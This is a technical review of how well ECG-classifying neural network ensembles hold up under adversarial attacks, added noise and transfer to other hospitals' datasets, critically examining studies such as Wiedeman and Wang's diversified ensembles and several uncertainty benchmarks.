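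The regression runs on batches of 64 recordings. With 64 features and a constant term, it has 65 coefficients for each feature it predicts, enough to fit all 64 recordings perfectly even if the two members have nothing in common. Wiedeman and Wang therefore use a random projection, which mixes the 65 columns into 32 with random weights. They draw new weights for each batch because with fixed weights the networks could decorrelate only part of their features. Even with 32 columns, unrelated predictors would explain about half the variation in 64 recordings by chance, so a low R² is hard to reach. They also choose the direction of the regression at random, since predicting one member from the other can be easier than the reverse.

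The members train one after another, so only one network has to be in memory at a time. The first trains normally, and the software saves its features for every training recording. The second trains on the usual classification loss plus 0.2 times the penalty, with the first member's saved features as the reference. For the third, the penalty is averaged over both earlier members. Decorrelation added about ten minutes to the nearly six hours that each network took.

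The penalty detects only linear relations. If one member's feature takes the values −1, 0 and 1 equally often and another member's feature is its square, R² is zero, although the first determines the second. A disturbance that changes the first feature could therefore change both. Complete decorrelation would also conflict with accuracy. The class scores are a linear function of these 64 numbers, so two accurate members must both have features related to the diagnosis, and therefore to each other.

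### Fourier partitioning

Any recording can be written as a sum of sine waves of different frequencies, and a filter weakens or removes some of them. In Fourier partitioning, the first member receives the full recording and the other two each receive a filtered version, during training and in use. The two filters are complementary, so the filtered recordings add up to the original. Wiedeman and Wang took the idea from work by Yin and colleagues, who found that networks can often classify images accurately from only their low or only their high frequencies. The filtering did not noticeably lengthen training.

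Unlike decorrelation, which changes what a member computes from a recording, partitioning changes the recording it receives, so any part of a disturbance that a member's filter removes cannot affect that member. But the first member receives the whole recording, and the other two have complementary filters, at least one of which passes half or more of any given frequency. Every disturbance therefore reaches at least two of the three members at half strength or more.

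### Comparison with DVERGE and adversarial training

Wiedeman and Wang compared their methods with two that are slower because they compute attacks during training. Adversarial training reduces each member's weaknesses but is not designed to make them differ between members. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) designed DVERGE to do that. It alters an image slightly until one member's internal features resemble those of a second image, then trains the other members to give the altered image its original label. On small photographs, only 3% to 6% of the attacks that fooled one member also fooled another, compared with 60% or more for two earlier diversification methods. Accuracy stayed low when the attacker had full access to the ensemble, as Yang and colleagues expected, because DVERGE spreads the weaknesses among the members without removing them.

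### The attacks and the experiment

The standard attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), searches in small steps for the change that most increases a network's error while altering each voltage by at most ε. On an ECG, it leaves square steps that no heart would produce. Han, Hu and colleagues, in *Adversarial Examples for Electrocardiograms* (2019), developed a version that allows only smooth changes. *Nature Medicine* published the work in 2020 as *Deep learning models for electrocardiograms are susceptible to adversarial attack*.

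Han and colleagues attacked a single network trained on the 2017 PhysioNet data. The smooth attack changed the diagnosis of 74% of the recordings that the network had classified correctly. Two specialists compared original and altered traces, and on average judged that 246.5 of 250 pairs belonged to the same class. They identified the altered trace 62% of the time with smooth attacks and 95% with standard ones. The team also made 1,000 variants of one successful attack by adding a little noise and smoothing the result. The network misclassified all of them, which shows that the vulnerable inputs were not isolated points. Han and colleagues suggest that people are harder to fool because they use coarser features, such as the interval between beats and the shape of the P wave, which small changes barely affect.

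Wiedeman and Wang used both attacks on ensembles of three networks, each with essentially the same design as the one Han and colleagues had attacked. They trained on 90% of each dataset and tested on the other 10% (about 850 recordings for PhysioNet). They excluded CPSC recordings with more than one diagnosis. Attack strength on PhysioNet ranged from 10, the level Han and colleagues had used, to 100. On CPSC, where they had rescaled voltages to between −1 and 1, it ranged from 0.025 to 0.175. At a strength of 0.15, every voltage can move by up to 7.5% of the full range. They do not report asking clinicians whether the most strongly altered traces still showed the original diagnosis.

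The study exists in two versions with different results. In the 2022 preprint, each attack targeted only the first member. The journal version, published in *Patterns* in December 2024, adapted the attacks to mislead all three members. Two of its sentences still describe an attack on one member, but its description of the method and its changed numbers indicate an attack on all three. The journal later published a correction disclosing that Wang was on its advisory board during submission and peer review.

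### Accuracy under attack

The table gives the percentage of correct diagnoses under the standard attack, at strength 100 on PhysioNet and 0.15 on CPSC. Figures marked "one" are for an attack on the first member and come from the 2022 preprint, while those marked "all" are for an attack on all three members and come from the journal version. The clean accuracies are from the preprint, and only DVERGE's changed later, by less than a percentage point.

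| Ensemble | PhysioNet clean | One | All | CPSC clean | One | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 83.8 | 4.1 | 0.8 | 80.3 | 3.6 | 0 |
| Decorrelation | 84.4 | 9.5 | 3.5 | 79.7 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Fourier partitioning | 86.8 | 19.8 | 0.4 | 79.8 | 3.4 | 0 |
| Both methods | 85.6 | 36.3 | 0.6 | 80.3 | 12.7 | 0 |
| DVERGE | 83.6 | 2.8 | 0.8 | 78.4 | 12.4 | 0.2 |
| Adversarial training | 83.4 | 15.0 | 9.6 | 58.4 | 16.9 | 1.3 |

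An attack on one member tests whether the attack transfers to the other two, because the ensemble can still be right if they are. If the attacked member gives the correct diagnosis a probability of 0.01 and the others give it 0.8, the average is 0.54 and the ensemble keeps its answer. If one of the others falls to 0.2, the average is 0.34 and the answer is probably wrong. The plain ensemble's accuracy under attack was 4.1% on PhysioNet, so attacking one member nearly always misled the others enough to change the result. Combining both methods raised accuracy under attack to 36.3% without reducing clean accuracy, but the ensemble still misread almost two recordings in three.

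The improvement on CPSC was smaller, from 3.6% to 12.7%, and DVERGE did almost as well with 12.4%. Decorrelation alone reduced accuracy there at every attack strength. Wiedeman and Wang suspect that its feature layer was too small. With nine classes instead of four, 64 numbers may be too few to hold features that predict the diagnosis but not each other. Adversarial training did best under this attack, but its clean accuracy of 58.4% would rule it out for most uses.

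This test may also have favoured partitioning. Only the attacked member saw the full recording, so the filters removed part of the attack before it reached the others. Some of the gain may come from that filtering rather than from differences in what the members had learned.

In the journal version, the accuracy gain disappeared. At strength 100 on PhysioNet, the plain ensemble classified about seven of 850 recordings correctly and the combined one about five. On CPSC at strength 0.15, neither classified any correctly. Under the weakest attack on all three members, the combined ensemble did worse than the plain one, scoring 59.0% against 66.8% on PhysioNet and 24.4% against 33.0% on CPSC. Partitioning seems to be responsible, since the ensemble that used only partitioning scored 59.0% and 23.0%. Wiedeman and Wang conclude that the combination does not substantially change accuracy under attack,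 but this understates the losses.

Decorrelation alone kept a modest advantage on PhysioNet, with 15.1% against 2.8% at strength 50. It also improved adversarial training, and the two together reached 23.7% at strength 100. Each figure is a single value with no spread over repeated training runs, so small differences may be due to chance. For example, the combined ensemble's lead on clean PhysioNet recordings is about 15 recordings.

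### Uncertainty under attack

The journal version's main claim is that the combined methods improve the uncertainty estimates. Uncertainty accuracy is the share of answers that are either correct and certain or wrong and uncertain. Under the standard attack on all three members, the combined methods raised it from 15.2% to 68.0% on PhysioNet at attack strength 100, and from 44.7% to 76.1% on CPSC at strength 0.15.

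These figures need care, because almost every answer was wrong. Let *a* be the ensemble's accuracy, and let *r* and *w* be the mean uncertainties of its right and wrong answers, on the scale from 0 to 1. Averaged over all thresholds,

uncertainty accuracy = a(1 − r) + (1 − a)w.

When *a* is zero, only *w*, the averaged incorrect-uncertain ratio, is left. The two published measures are indeed identical on CPSC at 0.15, at 44.65% for the plain ensemble and 76.09% for the combined one. An ensemble that gave every recording the maximum uncertainty would score 100% in that test.

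The formula also gives the mean uncertainty of the right answers, which neither version of the study reports. The table shows this mean for five conditions, calculated from the published averages. Each ensemble has its own uncertainty scale, so the useful comparison is between right and wrong answers within the same ensemble.

| Standard attack | Plain: right | Plain: wrong | Combined: right | Combined: wrong |
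|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, PhysioNet | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.09 | 0.20 |
| None, CPSC | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.36 |
| One member, PhysioNet, 100 | 0.75 | 0.36 | 0.61 | 0.51 |
| All members, PhysioNet, 10 | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.42 |
| All members, CPSC, 0.025 | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.71 | 0.64 |

On clean CPSC recordings, both ensembles are 80.3% accurate, but uncertainty accuracy falls from 77.9% for the plain ensemble to 71.5% for the combined one. This is because, as the table shows, diversification doubled the uncertainty of the right answers and raised that of the wrong ones by much less. A clinic using the combined ensemble would therefore have more false alarms on clean recordings, which would presumably be most of its recordings.

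Under the attack on one member, correct answers were more uncertain than wrong ones in both ensembles. This follows from how closely the members agree. Suppose the attacked member gives the correct one of two diagnoses a probability of 0.01 and the others give it 0.95. The ensemble is right, with an epistemic uncertainty of 0.50 nats. If the attack transfers to the others and lowers their probability to 0.1, the ensemble is wrong, but its epistemic uncertainty is only 0.02 nats. Deferring the more uncertain case would send the clinician the recording that the ensemble had classified correctly.

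The combined ensemble shows the same reversal on CPSC under the weakest attack on all members, but the plain ensemble does not. The published correct-certain ratios are consistent with this. Averaged over thresholds, 9.9% of the combined ensemble's certain answers were correct, compared with 34.6% of the plain ensemble's.

An ensemble can be very uncertain even when it is almost always wrong, because its members can make different errors. The attacks push each member away from the correct diagnosis but not towards any particular wrong one. One member might classify a normal recording as atrial fibrillation, the second as another rhythm and the third as noise. An attacker who knew that the hospital deferred uncertain cases could instead look for a change that made all three give the same wrong diagnosis. Wiedeman and Wang did not test this, so the high uncertainty they found may not hold against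 such an attacker.

Their simulation of deferral is better evidence for the method, because it depends only on the order of the uncertainty values. Half the recordings were clean and half attacked, mostly at the lower strengths. Simulated clinicians read the most uncertain cases without error, and the ensemble classified the rest. On the partly attacked CPSC data, the combined ensemble left considerably fewer mistakes than any other method. It also did better than the plain ensemble on the partly attacked PhysioNet data, but slightly worse on clean CPSC recordings. Much of the benefit could come from separating attacked recordings from clean ones, since the combined ensemble assigned high uncertainty to attacked CPSC recordings even when it classified them correctly. The equivalent in ordinary use would be flagging noisy recordings in general, including many that the ensemble can classify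 correctly.

### The hypothesis about noise, shift and unfamiliar inputs

In the journal version, Wiedeman and Wang repeat their untested hypothesis that the benefits of diversification may extend to noise, shifts between datasets and unfamiliar inputs. Because the accuracy gain is gone, any such benefit would now mainly be better uncertainty estimates.

The hypothesis could still hold even though the defence failed against attacks on all three members. Electrode noise is not designed to mislead every member at once, so members with different weaknesses could still compensate for each other's errors. But because noise is also not designed to exploit non-robust features, it may hardly affect them, as in the invented example above. If noise causes errors mostly by disturbing signs that every member uses, such as the shape of the QRS complex, giving the members different non-robust features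 would help little. Testing this would require comparing the members' errors on the same noisy recordings, which Wiedeman and Wang did not do.

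## Tests with noisy and damaged ECG recordings

The main tests of uncertainty estimates on noisy ECGs used plain ensembles, Monte Carlo dropout and related methods, but not diversified ensembles. They are still relevant to Wiedeman and Wang's hypothesis because they show where plain ensembles fall short on noisy recordings and what a fair test of diversified ensembles would need.

### Types of corruption

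The frequency ranges below are approximate.

| Corruption | Physical cause | Usual frequencies | Effect on the trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline wander | Breathing, body movement, poor skin contact | Below 0.5 Hz | Slow drift up and down |
| Muscle activity | Tremor, shivering, tense muscles | 20 Hz to several hundred Hz | Fast, irregular spikes |
| Electrode motion | An electrode shifts or the skin under it stretches | 1 to 10 Hz | Sudden jumps, some shaped like heartbeats |
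| Mains interference | Power lines and nearby equipment | 50 or 60 Hz, and multiples | Fine, regular ripple |
| Clipping | The signal exceeds the amplifier's range | No fixed band | Flattened peaks |
| Missing segment | Interrupted recording or transmission | No fixed band | A flat stretch |
| Lost lead | A disconnected electrode | No fixed band | A flat or meaningless channel |
| Wrong sampling rate | Device and software assume different rates | Rescales every frequency | A stretched or compressed trace |

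A simple filter can only remove noise outside the heartbeat's frequency band, which is mostly between 0.5 and 40 Hz. *Investigating the Generalizability of ECG Noise Detection Across Diverse Data Sources* (2025) lists baseline wander, mains interference and weak muscle noise as removable by standard filters, but not strong muscle noise or motion. Electrode motion shares its frequencies with the heartbeat, so a filter that removed it would also remove part of the ECG. Venton, Harris and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness of convolutional neural networks to physiological electrocardiogram noise*, warn that cleaning the signal may alter ST depression, which is a slow feature of the trace. In a Fourier-partitioned ensemble, baseline wander would mainly reach the members that receive low frequencies.

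The last four corruptions in the table damage the signal without adding outside noise. For instance, if software expects 500 measurements a second and receives 250, every beat appears to last half as long, and a heart rate of 70 looks like 140. The trace is still clean and may not look unusual to the model.

### How a noise test works

To test a classifier, a researcher adds a set amount of noise to clean recordings with known diagnoses and runs the classifier on them. The diagnosis of the clean recording serves as the right answer, so nobody has to label the noisy version. Repeating the test at higher noise levels shows how accuracy, calibration error and average uncertainty change. In a good model, accuracy falls slowly, uncertainty rises as accuracy falls, and calibration error stays small. Starting from clean recordings also lets researchers measure the errors of software that restores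 damaged ECGs, which requires a clean version of the same heartbeats. *TrustFlow-ECG* (2026) points out that naturally noisy recordings usually lack one.

The noise in these tests often comes from the MIT-BIH Noise Stress Test Database. According to PhysioNet, its makers recorded physically active volunteers with standard electrodes, placed on the limbs where the heartbeat did not show in the signal. From these recordings they assembled three half-hour noise records, one mainly of baseline wander, one of muscle noise and one of electrode motion. The database's own test recordings add noise to only two clean ECGs, in alternating two-minute stretches, but researchers now add the noise records to many other datasets.

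They set the amount of noise by the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR):

SNR = 10 log₁₀(P_signal / P_noise) = 20 log₁₀(A_signal / A_noise).

P is the average of the squared voltages, and A, the root-mean-square (RMS) amplitude, is the square root of P. The ratio of noise amplitude to signal amplitude is therefore 10^(−SNR/20), which is about 0.3% at 50 decibels (dB), 3% at 30 dB and 32% at 10 dB. The two amplitudes are equal at 0 dB, and the noise amplitude is about twice the signal amplitude at −6 dB.

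Suppose an ECG has an RMS amplitude of 0.16 millivolts and an excerpt of recorded noise has an RMS amplitude of 0.40 millivolts. For a test at a signal-to-noise ratio of 10 dB, the noise amplitude must be 32% of the ECG's, or 0.051 millivolts, so the researcher multiplies every value in the excerpt by 0.126 and adds the result to the ECG.

### Whole-signal and QRS-based SNR

Two tests at "10 dB" can contain very different amounts of noise, because researchers measure the signal in two ways. Some use the power of the whole recording, as in the example, and others use only the height of the QRS complexes.

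Most of an ECG's power comes from its QRS complexes, which fill perhaps a tenth of the recording, and the nearly flat remainder lowers the average power. A common shortcut is to give the QRS complexes the power of a sine wave of the same height. If those in the example measure 1 millivolt from lowest to highest point, their power is 1²/8, or 0.125, which gives an RMS amplitude of 0.35 millivolts instead of 0.16. With the same noise, the SNR is then almost 7 dB higher, so 10 dB by the QRS measure is only about 3 dB by the whole-signal measure.

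The whole-signal measure also depends on heart rate. A heart beating at 120 beats per minute instead of 60 produces twice as many QRS complexes in the same time, which roughly doubles the signal power. The added noise must then have about 41% more amplitude to reach the same SNR, although the individual beats are no taller. Atrial fibrillation often raises the heart rate, so a test at a fixed whole-signal SNR may add more noise to recordings from patients with the condition than to those from healthy people. Any baseline wander left in the "clean" recording also counts as signal and raises the amount of noise added.

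### The benchmark of Xia, Han and Mascolo

*Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification on Biosignal Classification Tasks under Dataset Shift* (Xia, Han and Mascolo, 2021) is an early benchmark of uncertainty estimates on corrupted signals. It covers three tasks: detecting COVID-19 from coughs, breathing and voice; detecting abnormal lung sounds; and classifying heart rhythm from an ECG. The ECG task used 8,224 single-lead recordings from the 2017 PhysioNet Challenge and three classes: normal rhythm, atrial fibrillation and other rhythms. A transformer classified 83% of clean recordings correctly.

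They compared five ways of producing probabilities:

- the ordinary network's softmax output;
- the same output after temperature scaling, with the constant fitted on clean recordings;
- Monte Carlo dropout with 10 passes;
- a Bayesian network, which learns a distribution for each weight instead of a single value;
- a plain ensemble of 10 networks, although more than five added little.

The reported ECG results cover three corruptions, each at five levels of severity. One imitates missing data by setting stretches of the recording to zero, and another imitates a sampling-rate mismatch by dropping data points at regular intervals.

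| Severity | Gaussian noise | Noise amplitude | Recording missing | Points dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 dB | 0.3% | 20% | 1 in 80 |
| 2 | 40 dB | 1% | 35% | 1 in 50 |
| 3 | 30 dB | 3% | 50% | 1 in 30 |
| 4 | 20 dB | 10% | 65% | 1 in 20 |
| 5 | 10 dB | 32% | 80% | 1 in 10 |

As severity rose, accuracy fell and all five methods became more overconfident. This can happen even when uncertainty rises. In a hypothetical example, accuracy drops from 83% to 60% while average confidence drops from 85% to 75%, so the gap between them grows from 2 to 15 points. Temperature scaling does not solve this problem, because a constant that corrects confidence on clean recordings may not correct it on noisy ones.

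The results were more troubling when segments of the recording were missing. The ensemble and the Bayesian network stayed fairly accurate with much of the recording gone, which is plausible for a rhythm diagnosis because a few seconds can be enough to show irregular beats. But their average uncertainty fell slightly, even though they had less evidence, and their calibration error rose slightly. A hospital that monitored average uncertainty to detect failing equipment would therefore have missed the problem.

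Xia and colleagues also show two individual ECGs with noise at 10 dB. The first had a normal rhythm. With noise, the ensemble's probability for "normal" fell from over 0.5 to 0.34 and its entropy rose from 1.0 to 1.1. They count this as a success because the answer stayed correct and the uncertainty rose. With three classes, however, the highest possible entropy is ln 3, or 1.10, and a probability of 0.34 is barely above one third. The answer was practically a guess, and deferral would have been the right response. The second ECG had an abnormal rhythm other than atrial fibrillation. With noise, the Bayesian network's answer changed to "normal", which was wrong, yet its entropy fell from 1.09, almost the maximum, to 0.98.

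Overall, Xia and colleagues rate the ensemble slightly better than the other methods, though it needs more computation. Their often-quoted finding that uncertainty barely separated corrupted recordings from clean ones, with an accuracy below 0.6 against 0.5 for guessing, comes from the lung-sound task, not the ECG task. The ECG comparison relies on averages over the whole test set, which cannot show whether wrong answers were more uncertain than right ones, and deferral depends on that difference.

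### Atrial fibrillation in Holter recordings

*Uncertainty estimation of deep learning models for atrial fibrillation detection* (Rahman, Rivolta and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 methods on recordings from Holter monitors, which patients wear for a day or longer. The task was to decide whether a ten-second, two-lead segment showed atrial fibrillation. All methods used versions of the same network, and most combined four sets of predictions.

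Three of the methods are variants of the plain ensemble that need fewer computing resources. A snapshot ensemble saves one network at several points during training and averages the saved copies' predictions. The members of a batch ensemble share most of their weights, and each member multiplies the shared weights by a small set of its own. A packed ensemble splits a single network into groups that work as separate small members.

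The table gives results on clean segments from one of the datasets, the Long-Term AF database.

| Method | F1 | ECE | Weights (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.948 | 0.230 | not given |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.899 | 0.095 | 1.00 |
| Plain ensemble | 0.903 | 0.092 | 1.00 |
| Snapshot ensemble | 0.950 | 0.061 | 0.99 |
| Batch ensemble | 0.972 | 0.020 | 0.26 |
| Packed ensemble | 0.996 | 0.007 | 0.07 |

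The packed ensemble's lead is striking for a model with a fourteenth of the plain ensemble's weights, but it may partly reflect the particular ECGs of a few test patients. The database has 84 patients, and Rahman and colleagues kept about a tenth of the data for testing, split by patient, so the 41,830 test segments come from only about eight people. The plain ensemble also detected atrial fibrillation less well than a single network, which is odd because averaging several networks rarely does harm. On a second dataset, IRIDIA-AF, the differences were much smaller, with F1 scores of 0.837 for the single network, 0.843 for the plain ensemble and 0.855 for the packed one.

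The noise test used white Gaussian noise, which has equal power at all frequencies, with a standard deviation of 0.01 to 0.055 millivolts. This gave signal-to-noise ratios from 23.5 down to 9.6 dB. The packed ensemble kept the highest F1 score for detecting atrial fibrillation, and the scores of the snapshot, batch and packed ensembles all held steady as the noise increased. But the study reports only F1 under noise. Its calibration figures and deferral results, in which F1 rose as the model withheld more of its low-confidence answers, do not cover noisy segments, so it does not show whether the models' confidence remained trustworthy in noise.

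The noise was also unusual. Rahman and colleagues filtered the recordings to between 0.5 and 40 Hz before adding the noise, reasoning that filtering already deals with baseline wander and mains interference. A recording with 128 measurements a second can contain frequencies up to 64 Hz, so more than a third of the added noise was above 40 Hz, where a deployed system's filter would have removed most of it. The test also left out electrode motion, which passes through such a filter.

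Calibration under noise has been studied more directly for heart sounds. *The Vote Hides the Failure* (2026) compared Monte Carlo dropout with an ensemble of four networks for detecting heart murmurs under four types of noise. With one network design, the ensemble was better calibrated, with an average ECE of 0.314 against 0.328 for dropout. With the other, dropout was better, at 0.210 against 0.222. These rankings held for every noise type and severity. Changing the network design affected ECE far more than changing the uncertainty method, and calibration was poor in all four cases.

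### Recorded noise and noisy training data

To test networks with noise recorded from people, Venton, Harris and colleagues took 2,678 twelve-lead ECGs showing atrial fibrillation, ST depression or a normal heart, filtered out the existing noise and added excerpts from the Noise Stress Test Database at 5 to 10 dB. They then converted lead II of each ECG into either a scalogram, which shows the frequencies present at each moment, or an attractor image, which shows the shape of the beats but not the heart rate. To classify the images, they retrained only the last layer of a network already trained on everyday photographs.

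| Training and test data | F1, scalogram | F1, attractor |
|---|---|---|
| Clean, tested on clean | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| All noise types, tested on the same | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| Clean, tested on all noise types | about 0.1 lower than on clean | almost 0.2 lower than on clean |

Noise reduced performance to a limited extent when the network had been trained on similar noise, and considerably more when it had not. Classification of normal ECGs worsened most when a network trained on clean data was tested on noisy data. When a network trained on noisy ECGs was tested on clean ones, performance fell by less than 0.05. Venton and colleagues therefore recommend training on noisy data when a hospital does not know how clean its future recordings will be.

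Baseline wander lowered the clean-trained network's score by less than 0.04, and the other noise types lowered it much more. The noise types were not quite equally strong, because Venton and colleagues scaled the mixture of all three to the chosen SNR and then applied the same factor to each component. Each component on its own was therefore generally weaker than an SNR of 5 to 10 dB implies, by an amount that differed between types. The noise they call "motion artefact" also has the database's label for muscle noise.

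In their follow-up study, Venton and Aston compared this recorded noise with noise that they had filtered out of the hospital ECGs and amplified. At the same SNRs, the hospital noise lowered the F1 score of a network trained on clean ECGs by about 0.1, a third of the loss with the recorded noise. Part of the difference may come from traces of hospital noise that the filter left in the "clean" training data. Even so, it is hard to judge how difficult a test is from its SNR without also knowing the type of noise.

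Neither study measured uncertainty, but their results suggest that a test of Wiedeman and Wang's hypothesis should include a plain ensemble trained on noisy recordings. If it does as well as a diversified ensemble, there is little reason to diversify to handle noise.

### Newer tests and foundation models

Recent tests have used more types of corruption. *TrustFlow-ECG*, which restores noisy ECGs and estimates the possible error in each restoration, was tested on baseline wander, muscle noise, electrode motion, mains interference and a mixture, each at five SNRs from 0 to 20 dB. *DeepArrhythmia* (2026) classified 5,374 individual heartbeats with noise at SNRs from 24 to 6 dB. Baseline wander at 6 dB lowered the F1 score over all beats only from 0.848 to 0.843. Gaussian noise made almost no difference down to 12 dB, and at 6 dB it mainly affected rarer beat types and beats that start in the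 ventricles, which the model has to recognise by their shape.

One result suggests that uncertainty estimates carry useful information about noise. The network in *Uncertainty-Aware Multi-view Arrhythmia Classification from ECG* (2025) combines several representations of the same ECG and takes the uncertainty of each into account. Under strong Gaussian noise, its performance fell less than that of versions that combined the same representations without using uncertainty. This evidence is indirect because the test measured diagnostic performance, not the quality of the uncertainty estimates.

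Foundation models are large networks that learn general features from a big collection of recordings before being adapted to particular tasks. This broad training gives them some protection against noise and damage. *TRACE* (2026) tested its own model, also called TRACE, and a foundation model, ECGFounder, on recordings with added noise, slow drift or two missing leads. On two of three datasets, TRACE had the higher F1 score on clean and noisy recordings, but ECGFounder did better under drift. With missing leads, ECGFounder scored 59.3 against TRACE's 58.8 on one of those two datasets. On the third dataset, ECGFounder scored higher in every condition, including on clean recordings.

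Losing most of the leads is a much harder test. *An ECG foundation model for zero-shot transfer from hospital to point-of-care devices* (2026) tested eight foundation models on lead I alone, which many portable devices record. Across all the diagnoses in PTB-XL, a public twelve-lead dataset, the AUROC for telling cases from non-cases ranged from 50.9%, close to the 50% expected by chance, to 76.3% for the study's own model. On another dataset, three models exceeded 94% while the other five scored between 51.7% and 71.4%. Large-scale pretraining does not guarantee that a model can cope with missing leads. Training on ECGs with missing leads may help more. In *TolerantECG*, Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2025) trained a foundation model on these and on noisy ECGs, and it ranked first or second across the conditions they tested on PTB-XL.

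These comparisons of foundation models score diagnoses by F1 or AUROC. A model that drops to chance on a single lead would be tolerable if its output indicated high uncertainty, but neither metric measures this.

### What makes a corruption test realistic

The noise levels in a test should bear some relation to those in the recordings a model will be used on. The unfiltered hospital ECGs that Venton and Aston used had an average SNR of 18.5 dB, with a standard deviation of 6.1, estimated from the noise their filter removed. Adding noise at 50 dB to such a recording raises its total noise power by less than 0.1%. Three of the five noise levels in Xia and colleagues' benchmark, 50 to 30 dB, therefore add less noise than an ordinary hospital ECG already contains. For recordings made during daily activities, *Atrial Fibrillation Detection with Arbitrary Leads via a Codebook-Based Reconstruction-Classification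 Framework* (2026) cites an average muscle noise level of about 10 dB, which is the benchmark's most severe level. In *Robust Remote ECG Monitoring under Energy Constraints*, Ibrahim, Meijer and colleagues (2026) base their QRS-based noise levels on field recordings rather than an arbitrary scale.

Noise is far worse in some settings, such as when a defibrillator has to classify the heart rhythm during chest compressions. *Sensor-Free Shockable Rhythm Classification During CPR Using the Existing ECG Channel* (2026) therefore adds compression noise at 0 and −3 dB, where the noise has up to twice the power of the heartbeat signal, and combines it with up to three other noise types. It reports every result with its test condition, because an error rate at one noise level may not hold at another. For the same reason, a deferral threshold that a hospital has chosen on clean recordings may not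 be suitable for noisy ones.

Noise in real twelve-lead ECGs is also correlated across leads. The leads are differences between electrode voltages, so a disturbance at one electrode appears in several of them in fixed proportions. If the voltage at the left-arm electrode rises by 0.3 millivolts, lead I rises by 0.3 and lead III falls by 0.3, while lead II, which compares the left leg with the right arm, does not change. Each chest lead falls by 0.1, because its reference is the average of three limb electrodes. *TRACE* instead adds independent noise to each lead, which a network can partly average out by comparing leads. Electrode noise is harder to average out and more likely to cause errors in all members of an ensemble at once. Using recorded noise does not fully solve the problem, because the Noise Stress Test Database has only two channels, which Ibrahim and colleagues reuse across all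 twelve leads.

Simulations of lost leads have a similar weakness. Setting two randomly chosen leads to zero imitates two disconnected chest electrodes fairly well, but a disconnected left-arm electrode would disturb every lead except lead II.

The database is also small. Its half hour of electrode motion contains only 180 separate ten-second excerpts. If researchers draw training and test noise from the same half hour, a network can learn to recognise those particular excerpts and appear more robust than it is. Setting aside part of each noise record for testing would prevent this.

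A noisy ECG must also remain readable enough to support its original label, because at low SNRs the evidence for that diagnosis may be gone. Clinicians can judge when this has happened. In *Quantifying deep neural network uncertainty for atrial fibrillation detection with limited labels*, critical care physicians labelled ten-second ECGs from intensive care and could abstain if unable to identify the rhythm. All but two abstentions were due to an unclear or noisy trace. A corruption test could have clinicians label a sample of its artificially noisy ECGs in the same way, and score the unreadable ones separately.

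## Tests on other hospitals, devices and patients

External validation imitates a model's move to another hospital by testing it on data from an institution or dataset not used in its training. Unlike a noise test, which changes one property of a recording and keeps its diagnosis the same, such a move changes several things at once, sometimes including the criteria for a correct diagnosis. External validation shows how much performance the model might lose, but rarely what caused the loss.

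### What differs between ECG datasets

Wang and Lu (2026), in *Label-efficient cross-population transfer learning for electrocardiographic risk stratification*, compared samples from three public datasets.

| | PTB-XL (Germany) | Chapman–Ningbo (China) | MIT-BIH Arrhythmia (US) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recordings | 7,371 | 4,574 | 576 segments from 48 recordings |
| Leads | 12 | 12 | 2 |
| Measurements per second | 100 | 500 | 360 |
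| Median age | 61 | 51 | not recorded |
| Mean heart rate | 80 | 114 | 82 |
| Normal | 48.7% | 11.0% | 50.0% |
| Heart attack | 21.0% | 0.1% | none |
| Inverted T waves | 1.8% | 15.3% | none |
| Premature ventricular beats | 4.9% | none | 24.5% |

These are differences between the samples, not the countries. The Chinese sample contains no atrial fibrillation, which any general hospital sees often, so the selection of recordings must have partly determined its makeup.

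Labelling rules are another source of difference. Wang and Lu translated each dataset's diagnostic codes into 13 shared classes. They did not count a fast but otherwise ordinary rhythm as normal, and they kept recordings whose codes matched none of the classes, marking every class absent. Another team could reasonably choose different rules and get a different result from the same model.

Disease frequency can change a score even if the model reads each type of ECG equally well everywhere. In the datasets that Barandas and colleagues used, 12.6% of recordings from the Chinese CPSC collection showed ST depression, compared with 0.9% of those from a hospital collection in the US state of Georgia. A hypothetical model might detect 80% of cases and raise a false alarm on 5% of other recordings. Among 1,000 CPSC recordings, it would find about 101 of 126 cases and raise 44 false alarms, for an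 F1 score of 0.75. Among 1,000 from Georgia, it would find 7 of 9 cases and raise 50 false alarms, for an F1 score of 0.22. The AUROC for ST depression would be the same in both places, because it measures how well the model ranks cases above non-cases, regardless of how many there are of each.

### From China to Georgia and Germany

Barandas and colleagues ran the most detailed ECG study of uncertainty at other hospitals. They trained their models on 80% of the 6,871 CPSC recordings and kept 687 for testing. They also tested the models on all 4,301 recordings in the Georgia dataset, G12EC, and on 20,214 from PTB-XL. Before training, they gave all recordings the same length and sampling rate and filtered them to 1–40 Hz, so the test leaves out some of the device differences a hospital would encounter.

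They compared five methods built on the same network design:

- a single network;
- Monte Carlo dropout;
- a Laplace approximation, which places a bell-shaped distribution around the weights of an already trained network and draws samples from it;
- a plain ensemble of 15 networks;
- a bootstrap ensemble of 15 networks, each trained on a different random resample of the training recordings.

The plain ensemble's F1 score fell from 0.856 on CPSC to 0.736 on G12EC and 0.559 on PTB-XL. The single network's score fell from 0.826 to 0.715 and 0.567, so averaging 15 networks did little to prevent the loss. The ensemble's AUROC for diagnosis also fell, from 0.903 to 0.831 and 0.724, which suggests that differences in disease frequency were not the only cause.

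### Two meanings of "normal"

Part of the loss on PTB-XL came from the labels. To find the cause, Barandas and colleagues measured the Wasserstein distance between the network's internal features in the training and test data for each diagnosis. This distance is the least total movement needed to turn one collection of points into another. Diagnoses with a larger distance tended to lose more performance (r = −0.92). The "normal" class had an unusually large distance and poor results in PTB-XL, but not in G12EC.

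PTB-XL originally had separate labels for a normal ECG and for sinus rhythm, the ordinary rhythm set by the heart's own pacemaker. A patient with a bundle branch block can be in sinus rhythm, but that patient's ECG is not normal. The organisers of a 2020 PhysioNet competition merged the two labels into "normal sinus rhythm", and Barandas and colleagues used the competition's labels. In CPSC, only normal ECGs had the merged label. A model trained on CPSC could therefore correctly report a bundle branch block and still be penalised on PTB-XL for omitting "normal sinus rhythm". PTB-XL had 2,704 annotations that combined the merged label with another diagnosis, and the other two datasets had none.

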